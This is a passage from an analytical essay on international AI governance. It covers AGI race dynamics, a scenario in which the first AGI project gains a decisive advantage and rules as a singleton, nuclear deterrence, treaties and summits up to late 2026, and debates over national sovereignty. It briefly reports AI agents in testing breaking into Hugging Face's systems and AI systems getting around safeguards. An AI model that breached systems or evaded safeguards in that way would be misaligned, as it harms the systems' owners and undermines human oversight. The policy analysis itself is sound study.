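Different estimates of the risk could be enough to prevent agreement between two governments. Suppose that in the illustrative game one government puts the risk at 2 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer that both hold back, but if the first races, its best response is to race too, so both end up racing.

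Shared evidence about the danger might therefore help before any treaty, and joint safety research could supply some of it. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government could publish methods for keeping AI under control even if it had little hope of an agreement.

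### The first project as a world government

A race could also create an authority above states without any agreement. Forethought, a British research organisation, argues in its note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. In this scenario, people stay in charge of the AI and govern through it, whereas Ira Straus hoped that an AGI would set up a government of its own.

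The project's governing board would get its power from deciding how the AI behaves. Developers can set out a system's aims and limits in a document called a model specification or constitution. The board would probably keep the final say over this document, including the right to change it. If the AI reliably followed the document, the board would control the AGI and any more advanced systems the AGI helped build.

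The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the improved AI speeds it up further. Amadori and colleagues explain how this might turn a small lead into a very large one. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. But the rival might still reach the same point three months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage in that time or find a way to slow its rival down.

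In the last step, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought defines as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely. Forethought imagines a project that automates almost the whole economy, quickly builds an army, disarms other powers without bloodshed and prevents anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could give power back to other governments, but they could not force it to. It would then be a singleton, even if it never called itself a government.

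Forethought presents this as a serious possibility, not a forecast. It depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and needs little help from outside the project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government has far more force and could take it over. A government's project would face only foreign opposition, and an alliance that included the makers of advanced chips would face less of it. The note also suggests how such an alliance might choose its members and divide votes.

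### What might stop a winner?

Even a superintelligence would need time to turn its ideas into power. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant plan for drone swarms. Somebody would still have to build the factories, organise production and teach an army to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with different goals and information. Forethought expects AI to take over most of this work eventually, but ordinary factories would have to make the first robots. The longer this build-up took, the more time rivals would have to catch up.

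Rivals could also steal the leader's work. In another chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers. A rival with a stolen model would still need enough computing power to run it, so a leader with many more chips might keep part of its advantage. Theft could prevent one country from dominating the rest, but it could also give a dangerous model to a less careful government.

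Nuclear weapons are probably the greatest obstacle to a single winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines and missiles, or by helping autonomous weapons destroy a country's command systems before it could strike back. Fearon thinks deterrence would survive. He points out that North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of an enemy's weapons in one attack or stop almost every weapon the enemy fired in reply.

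Fearon doubts that AI could achieve either. A threatened country could add decoys, move missiles on trucks or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's territory. If sensors could find submarines in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work on the day of the attack, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. However intelligent the AI was, it would have little basis for telling a president that the attack was likely to succeed.

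Fearon says that the argument also covers superintelligence, but accepts that it would fail against an AI that could control people's minds. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be real even if it is hard to imagine, and compare people guessing at a superintelligence's methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Nobody can rule out such methods, but Fearon answers that if we may credit AI with any power that physics allows, no policy could protect anyone and there is little left to discuss. The gorilla comparison is a reason to be less confident in deterrence, but it does not show that a decisive advantage is likely.

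Even if deterrence holds, it mainly protects nuclear-armed states against conquest. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take land from them. A country with the best AI might also control access to the most advanced medicines and machines, and other states could not use nuclear threats to force it to sell them. That country would have enormous influence, but it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense as long as Russia or China could safely keep building its own AI.

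Rivals would also have reason to act before anyone had won. Patell and Guest think a decisive advantage may well be impossible, but they warn that fear of one might still lead foreign governments to start a preventive war. Forethought considers a less violent outcome, in which other countries threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until the leader shares its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Threats to sabotage data centres might have a similar effect, and such threats could bring the countries back to negotiation.

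The leading country might try to calm its rivals by promising never to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that rivals would have reason to doubt this promise, because a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about penalties that matter to it today, such as a damaged reputation. Its leaders could also change, or change their minds once domination became possible. But rivals may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading country will achieve it or that it would last, so a moderately believable promise might still be enough to prevent an attack.

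The two routes could also combine. In 2024, the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States first secure a clear lead, then offer China and others a share of superintelligence's benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accept limits on the technology. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if China lets the United States get that far without attacking, and if the American government still wants a safety agreement after it has won. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not produce such a bargain, although a decisive advantage in AI would give the United States much more power than a few bombs did.

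The timing of a deal would affect what kind of authority it created. Rivals that could still hurt each other would probably insist on a treaty they could leave. If one side had already won, the others might sign the same document, but they could hardly refuse to sign or expect to be able to leave.

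## How far have governments gone in governing AI together?

In early December 2026, the European Union was still the only supranational body with AI rules in force that bound member governments even if they objected. Two newer treaties covered only the states that joined them, and most of what governments agreed in the autumn of 2026 had no legal force.

| Instrument | Step | Are the United States and China in it? | What must states do? |
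|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Supranational authority | No, but their companies must obey it in Europe | Apply common rules to AI on the European market |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Intergovernmental agreement, not yet in force | The US has signed but not ratified; China has not signed | Protect human rights when public bodies use AI, and address risks from companies |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Informal coordination | Both are UN members, but the US voted against the panel's membership | Nothing |
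| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Intergovernmental agreement, with the body not yet running | China only | Cooperate, with few limits on their own AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Informal coordination | Neither | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Informal coordination | Both | Talk; no public rule on what to report |
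| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Informal coordination | Neither government, but some US companies | Nothing legally binding |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Informal coordination | Both | Keep a political promise about military AI |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies in every member state without a vote in the national parliament. Such laws need the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments, which means at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep general-purpose models free of binding rules, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral in Paris. All 27 governments backed a compromise in February 2024, so none was outvoted.

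The strictest rules for AI models apply to those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Their developers must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require the company to withdraw a model from the European market. A voluntary code gives companies one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the law still applies to it.

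The Act exempts AI that governments use only for defence or national security, the fields in which EU members have always given up the least control. Its duties also depend on a company offering its model in Europe, so a laboratory in California that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use would mostly fall outside the law.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, because the technical standards were not ready and companies had complained about the cost. In 2026 the Parliament and the national governments both backed new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. The rules for the most capable models kept their original timetable. As well as weakening the rules, the Commission's proposal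 sought to centralise some of their enforcement, by moving supervision from national authorities to the AI Office for products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The AI Act is good evidence for Haas's theory of spillover. The EU had regulated its single market for decades, and companies that sold software in all 27 countries did not want 27 sets of rules. But the Act only extended an existing authority to a new subject, so it is much weaker evidence that AI could lead states to create such an authority where they have none.

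### Two treaties with few demands

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more choice about how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main obligations to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". No government has to apply the treaty to national security.

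The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories by late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026, and the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. The EU plans to use its AI Act to meet its treaty obligations concerning private companies, so ratification adds little for them. Countries that have signed but not ratified, such as the United States, have at most a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

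China proposed a different body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

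The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was still working to get it running, the business news outlet Yicai reported.

WAICO's main tasks are to harmonise technical standards, help different AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice by a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries. China also wants the organisation to train people and widen access to AI in developing countries. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, described WAICO as a platform for exchange that respects sovereign equality. It assured countries that joining would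 not bring "unnecessary" limits on their AI development or stop them from working with others.

On these descriptions, WAICO is closer to the telegraph union of 1865, whose members had little reason to cheat, than to the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed WAICO at the Shanghai conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

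### Summits and the United Nations

By the autumn of 2026, governments had been meeting about frontier AI for almost three years. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce enough. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later, more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. Support had become much broader, but none of the four agreements was binding, and the later declarations had more to do with growth and access to AI than with catastrophe.

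The summits also led several countries to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Their network compares testing methods and is probably the closest thing so far to the joint testing office that a functionalist would expect to grow into a larger agency. It cannot require members to test anything, and China is not a member.

The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body deals with military AI or can make rules. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

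### The autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, the UN panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

Finland and Norway published their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on the same day. Its signatories cited AI systems that had got around safeguards in tests and entered real computer systems without permission. They asked companies to accept outside evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call governments together when AI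 reached certain capability levels.

Such an institution could be on different steps of the ladder, depending on its powers. If it published standards and organised meetings, it would resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members can usually opt out of a standard by giving notice. It would be a supranational authority if its inspectors could enter a data centre over the national government's objections. The signatories had promised only to explore the idea, so they did not have to choose.

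By 21 September, leaders of 20 countries had signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Aguirre counts 22 countries, but the list's 22 names include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France had not signed, though other leaders could still add their names. Kazakhstan had signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement, so at least one government did not treat them as alternatives.

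In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, Guterres proposed "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

At France's request, the Security Council met the next day to hear from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for common standards for testing models and a way to verify what they can do. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any new global governance structure, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)).

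The Security Council was a significant place to hold this argument because it can already bind every UN member. In 2004, for instance, it ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle do the same for dangerous AI models without any new institution. The Council is therefore a kind of supranational authority for most countries, though it seldom uses its power to legislate. The exceptions are its five permanent members, which include both leading AI powers and can veto anything aimed at themselves.

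President Xi Jinping then travelled to Washington for a three-day summit with Trump. On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, which analysts called useful but not a major breakthrough (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's new name for all AI, with the next meeting due by November. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

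Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline let the two governments talk in an emergency but did not require them to report anything. They did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Like the hotline before 1971, the AI channel lets governments talk but does not require them to report anything.

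In Paris on 9 November, the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on AI safety with ten companies. All of these governments except France had already signed the Call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. They agreed to work towards a common way of evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" had set or recognised (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)), wording that leaves each country with the final say over standards.

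Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This went further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But compliance would be very hard to check. An officer who approved a machine's list of targets after a few seconds' thought would arguably count as involved, and neither country is likely to let the other watch its commanders at work.

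The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

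### Did alarm raise the level of commitment?

The Hugging Face break-in and the alarm of September have not so far pushed governments toward supranational governance of AI. The European Union passed the AI Act two years before the break-in, and governments had negotiated both treaties before September. Everything governments did in the autumn was the weakest form of cooperation, except for China's ratification of an agreement that China had written to avoid burdening the members.

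Alarm changed what governments were willing to discuss. The Paris summit of 2025 focused largely on investment and economic growth. In September 2026, 20 governments endorsed the idea of an international body that could help verify what AI companies were doing. Although Trump talked of winning, he agreed to discuss accidents with his main competitor.

Ten weeks is also a short time in diplomacy. Governments took two years to get from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol, and 23 years from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They often begin with a declaration and make it binding later, as they did with human rights between 1948 and 1966. And a break-in at a software company is a much weaker shock than the destruction of a city. The record up to December 2026 therefore counts against the idea that frightening incidents quickly push governments to accept higher authority,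 but it is weak evidence about what they would do after a disaster, and weaker still about a theory like Wendt's, which has a time frame of a century or two.

### Who has accepted anything binding?

The United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI, have not accepted any international limit on what they may build. The United States has signed one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's, but has not ratified it. The United Kingdom, which has an important AI industry and one of the best-known safety institutes, has also signed that treaty without ratifying it. China has ratified a different treaty, which its state broadcaster says will not hold back its AI development. France is the clearest exception, because the French company Mistral has to obey the EU's AI Act and the French government could not exempt it.

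OpenAI and Anthropic must answer to the European Commission for the models they sell in Europe, although their own government recognises no authority above itself on AI. They could withdraw from the European market to avoid the rules, but they would lose considerable revenue. The EU has therefore acquired some supranational power over frontier AI without the consent of the United States, where most of it is made. That power comes from the size of the European market, and it would shrink if Europeans came to need American models more than the companies needed European customers.

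### Great-power bargaining as a rival explanation

Someone who assumed only that states look after their own interests, without drawing on Herz or Wendt, might have predicted most of these events. Strong countries would refuse rules that could cost them their lead. They would accept a hotline because it requires little of them and neither side wants an accidental war. Each would also recruit partners on its own terms, as China has done with WAICO and as Kratsios tried to do when he invited allies to share in the benefits of American technology. Countries with little frontier AI would ask for a global institution because it would give them a say over systems that others control.

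The US–China incident channel is weak evidence for either explanation. Two countries in a Prisoner's Dilemma that meant to keep racing would still want such a channel to avoid misreading an accident as an attack, and two countries in a Stag Hunt might set one up as a first step towards trusting each other.

The demands of the weaker countries are more informative. If they only wanted a larger share of the benefits, they would ask for the training, technology and common standards that WAICO offers. The signatories of the Call asked for fair access to AI, but gave more space to testing, verification and capability thresholds, none of which would make them richer. Fear of the technology probably explains this emphasis better than bargaining does. It may also explain why Altman and Amodei asked governments for safeguards, though large companies can have commercial reasons to want common rules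 that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

Bargaining still explains what the great powers have done better than technological pressure does, because at each point they chose the option that required them to give up the least. Technology seems to have changed what they bargain over and how urgently others press them, but not how much authority they are prepared to give up. A much worse accident would test the two explanations. If Washington and Beijing responded with a better hotline and more chip controls, that would be strong evidence for bargaining. If either of them let inspectors it could not overrule into its leading laboratories, technological pressure would have led a great power to give up authority, which no incident in 2026 came close to doing.

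## Why do governments and critics defend national sovereignty over AI?

Governments that refuse a higher authority over AI say that a nation has the right to decide for itself, and seldom give their own advantage as the reason. Self-interest may explain why they appeal to this right, but it doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

### What governments say

The United States has made the bluntest case for national sovereignty over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In the same speech, which appears in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny and conquest.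 He preferred to rely on free citizens, prudent statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations".

Kratsios went further five months later at the New Delhi summit, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. He also thought that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies and shut poorer countries out of the AI economy.

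President Trump repeated the refusal at the UN on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to people who had predicted disaster from global warming (Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026)). He said American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary, and complained of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected" (The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026)).

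In 2025 the United States rejected international oversight of AI, which the UN had not proposed. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that regulation would stay with sovereign states (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, NBC News). The American worry was better founded by September 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres was asking for a multilateral system of AI risk management with independent oversight (Jeong, 2026, *First Day of the UN General Assembly in New York*).

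China also appeals to sovereignty, but it supports a central role for the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI, and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. At the 2025 Security Council meeting, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, criticised governments that define national security too broadly and put up technological barriers, an obvious reference to American limits on chip sales. China therefore uses sovereignty to defend both its political system and its access to foreign technology.

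Emmanuel Macron, the French president, fears dependence on the United States or China. He rejected "vassalization" at Davos in January 2026 (Digital Watch's *Special Address by Emmanuel Macron President of France*). In September he asked countries that did not want to be vassals of either one to pool their money and computing power and build an open-source frontier model together (Duma's *Macron Calls for an Alternative Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

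Unlike Kratsios, many poorer countries want more global governance because they fear for their sovereignty. At the 2025 meeting, Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled that ships had carried Africans into slavery and that gunpowder had later killed them in great numbers. He wanted a global framework to limit the power of the few countries and companies that control AI. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and said the continent refused to be a testing ground for military AI. Pakistan's defence minister asked for UN-based rules, with a voice for developing countries, so that AI would not become a technological monopoly.

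These governments do not want the owners of the technology to write the rules. This objection applies equally to some global bodies and to having no global body.

### Self-determination and harm to foreigners

People in different countries disagree about privacy, religion and how much risk is worth taking. If each country makes its own rules, more people can live under rules they accept. They can also vote out a government that handles AI badly, which they could not do with a global regulator, though such a body might be democratic in some other way. Self-determination matters especially in former colonies, where people remember being governed from abroad, supposedly for their own good.

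These are good arguments for most uses of AI. Whether a country's schools may mark essays with a chatbot, or its police may use face recognition, matters mainly to the people who live there. The arguments are much weaker when a model trained in one country could help someone start an epidemic in another.

Suppose a country with 4 per cent of the world's people is deciding whether to allow a risky training run. Its citizens would gain 10 units, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in which the world would lose 2,000, spread evenly over everybody. The world's expected loss is 20, but the country's share is only 0.8. A government that faithfully served only its own voters would allow the run, even though the world's expected loss is twice the country's gain. Better democracy at home would not help, because the voters would be getting what they wanted.

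Defenders of sovereignty can answer that states have dealt with such harm before without a common ruler, and that sovereignty in law has never included a right to inflict it. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind to another. Canada paid compensation.

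But the tribunal could measure the damage afterwards and put a price on it. Compensation would be little use after an epidemic, and none if people had lost control of a superintelligence. For dangers of that size, foreigners need some say before the training run begins.

### The freedom to leave

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, opposes world government even though he dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, he argues that people need to be able to leave a government they dislike. A single vote almost never changes the result of an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy. People who move to another country, which Somin calls "foot voting", get the government they choose, so they have a much better reason to learn about it. Under a world government, voters would have to follow the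 affairs of the whole planet, and those who disliked the results could not move to a country with a different government.

Somin also values competition between governments. They try to attract workers and investment, and they can copy what works elsewhere, as many copied Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. He doubts that a federal constitution would preserve this variety for long, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises.

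Governments can already learn from one another's AI policies. When the European Union had to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI, other governments could watch and adjust their own plans. If the rules had been global, every country would have had the same difficulty at once, and there would have been no country with a different approach to compare results with.

The freedom to leave protects people less against AI made abroad. A Kenyan who moves to Portugal is no safer from a pandemic that an American or Chinese AI model helped cause. Most people also cannot easily move. The UN estimated that 304 million people, 3.7 per cent of the world's population, were living outside their country of birth or citizenship in 2024. Somin favours lowering the barriers to migration and grants that a world government might do so, but he wouldn't count on it.

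AI companies can move to another country more easily than most people can. A government that wants their investment may offer weaker safety rules. If most of the risk falls on foreigners, as in the example of the training run, that government may benefit overall, and competition then rewards the wrong policy. Letting countries try different rules is valuable as long as a failure mainly hurts the country that tried it and the others can still learn from it.

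Somin's argument is therefore a better reason to keep a global AI body narrow than to do without one. If its only power were to stop certain large training runs, people could still flee a corrupt or oppressive government, and countries could still compete on taxes, schools and most uses of AI. Somin would reply that powerful global institutions may grow into a world state without being called one. That danger is real, and the history of federations he cites is some evidence for it. Even the International Telegraph Union later took on telephones and radio. But such growth is not certain, since Euratom has kept to nuclear energy.

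### Is a world state unnecessary?

Other critics argue that states can avoid lawlessness without a common ruler. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius described in 1625 how states can form a society without a government by recognising duties to one another. Hedley Bull, a twentieth-century scholar of international relations, identified international law, diplomacy and the balance of power as the institutions that hold such a society together.

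In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows. He feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy as dissatisfied peoples tried to leave. He preferred a league of free republics, and expected trade and gradual agreement on principles to bring them closer together. Modern defenders of this view add that a world of many states protects different cultures and gives new ideas more places to start.

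Technology has weakened part of Kant's argument against a world state. A government can now send an order across the world in a second, and a computer can monitor places that no eighteenth-century official could have reached. Making people feel loyal to a distant authority is still hard, as Ernst Haas found after underrating nationalism in Europe. But fast communication also makes it easier to hold a despotism together, so a world state might last longer than Kant expected without being any more welcome.

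His alternative needs time, and it needs members that are republics with similar principles. The United States and China do not meet that description, and they might have to deal with superintelligence long before they agree on principles. The case against a world state is also compatible with substantial supranational authority. An inspectorate with the final say over a few dozen data centres would not need its own army, and governments would still deal with one another much as Grotius described.

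### Dependence and unequal power

A country can reject a global regulator and still have little control over the AI its people use. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. The companies decide what those systems will discuss, what they cost and when to withdraw them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council in 2025 that nations could cede their sovereignty to companies or to the models themselves.

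Older technologies give some idea of what this dependence can mean. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near occupied Crimea, where it wanted to guide drone boats against the Russian fleet. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself, but the court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with an open-source German product.

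American policy adds to this dependence even as American officials praise sovereignty. The US government decides which countries may buy the most advanced chips, and it offers its partners "sovereign AI ecosystems" built on American technology. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the 2025 executive order behind these exports is meant to keep the United States dominant by spreading American technology, standards and governance models worldwide. A buyer would own its data centre but might still need American permission to replace the chips.

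A vote in a global regulator on which models were safe to sell would give a country that imports its AI more influence than it has now. This is a good reply to the American argument when Kratsios makes it to such countries. It is much less persuasive to the United States, which makes the technology and would be giving up control it already has.

It also assumes that the vote would give a country real influence. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes. The most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. If an AI authority worked the same way, a poor country might exchange a foreign company's power, which it can lawfully resist, for rules it had a duty to obey and could not change. Giving each country one vote would prevent this, but the leading AI powers would probably stay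 out. An AI body could instead copy the Montreal Protocol's compromise and require separate majorities of richer and poorer members.

### Can a state use its sovereignty to accept a higher authority?

Macron considers international law compatible with sovereignty. In his September speech, he described it as limits that sovereign powers had voluntarily set for themselves. On this view, a government that accepts AI inspections is exercising its sovereignty, much as a person exercises their freedom when they sign a contract.

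Judges have also held for a century that states keep their sovereignty when they make treaties. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal, arguing that it was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and had a sovereign right to block such cargoes. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923, because the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all countries at peace with Germany. The judges denied that a state abandons its sovereignty by making a treaty, and called the right to make treaties "an attribute of State sovereignty".

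The case also shows that a country may sign a treaty it considers unfair. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles because the Allies threatened to invade. A poor country that joined an AI authority because it had no other way to get chips would be under less pressure than Germany was, but its signature would still not prove that it thought the terms were fair.

Consent also justifies an agreement less as time passes. A parliament that accepted inspections in 2027 could not know what the inspectors would forbid in 2040, and many voters in 2040 would never have had a say. A right to leave would reduce this problem but also weaken the agreement. An agreement that a country cannot realistically refuse or leave therefore comes close to sacrificing self-determination, though Kratsios is wrong to suggest that every binding agreement does so.

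### What governments try to control

AI sovereignty programmes aim for practical control. Kratsios listed their targets as infrastructure, data, models and policies within a country's borders. He also said that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. Chip production is evidence for this, because American companies design most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and that company depends on machines that only one Dutch company can make. A government that wants more control usually builds data centres at home, keeps sensitive data there and pays for models in its own languages.

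India's programme gives an idea of the cost. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (then roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. About 44 per cent was for computing power and 19 per cent for a centre to develop Indian models. By Kratsios's figures, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of India's five-year budget about every sixteen hours. Much of the computing power India bought also runs on American-designed chips.

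European countries are trying to reduce this gap by working together. On 2 December 2026 the French president's office announced EFAI, a European public-private venture for "sovereign AI research" (Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026)). Eight European groups also agreed in Paris to collaborate to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). If several countries jointly own a frontier model, they will have to agree on who may use it and when it is safe to release. Fear of dependence could therefore move some decisions from the national to the European level, even as governments continue to defend their sovereignty against global governance.

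Such programmes could make a worldwide agreement harder, because each additional country with a frontier model is another government that must consent. More competitors could also make a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. One shared project would add fewer competitors than a dozen national ones, but the model Macron proposes would be open-source. Once its developers had published the weights, anyone could copy them and remove the safeguards, and no later treaty could recall the copies.

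National AI programmes could also give weaker states something to bargain with. Suppose an AI importer and an AI exporter can make a deal worth 20 in total, and they split equally whatever it adds to what they could get alone. If the exporter could get 8 alone and the importer nothing, the deal adds 12, so the importer receives 6. If a national programme let the importer get 4 alone, the deal would add only 8, and the importer would receive 8 (its own 4 plus half of what the deal adds). The programme raises the importer's share by 2, so as a way to bargain it is worth having only if it costs less than 2.

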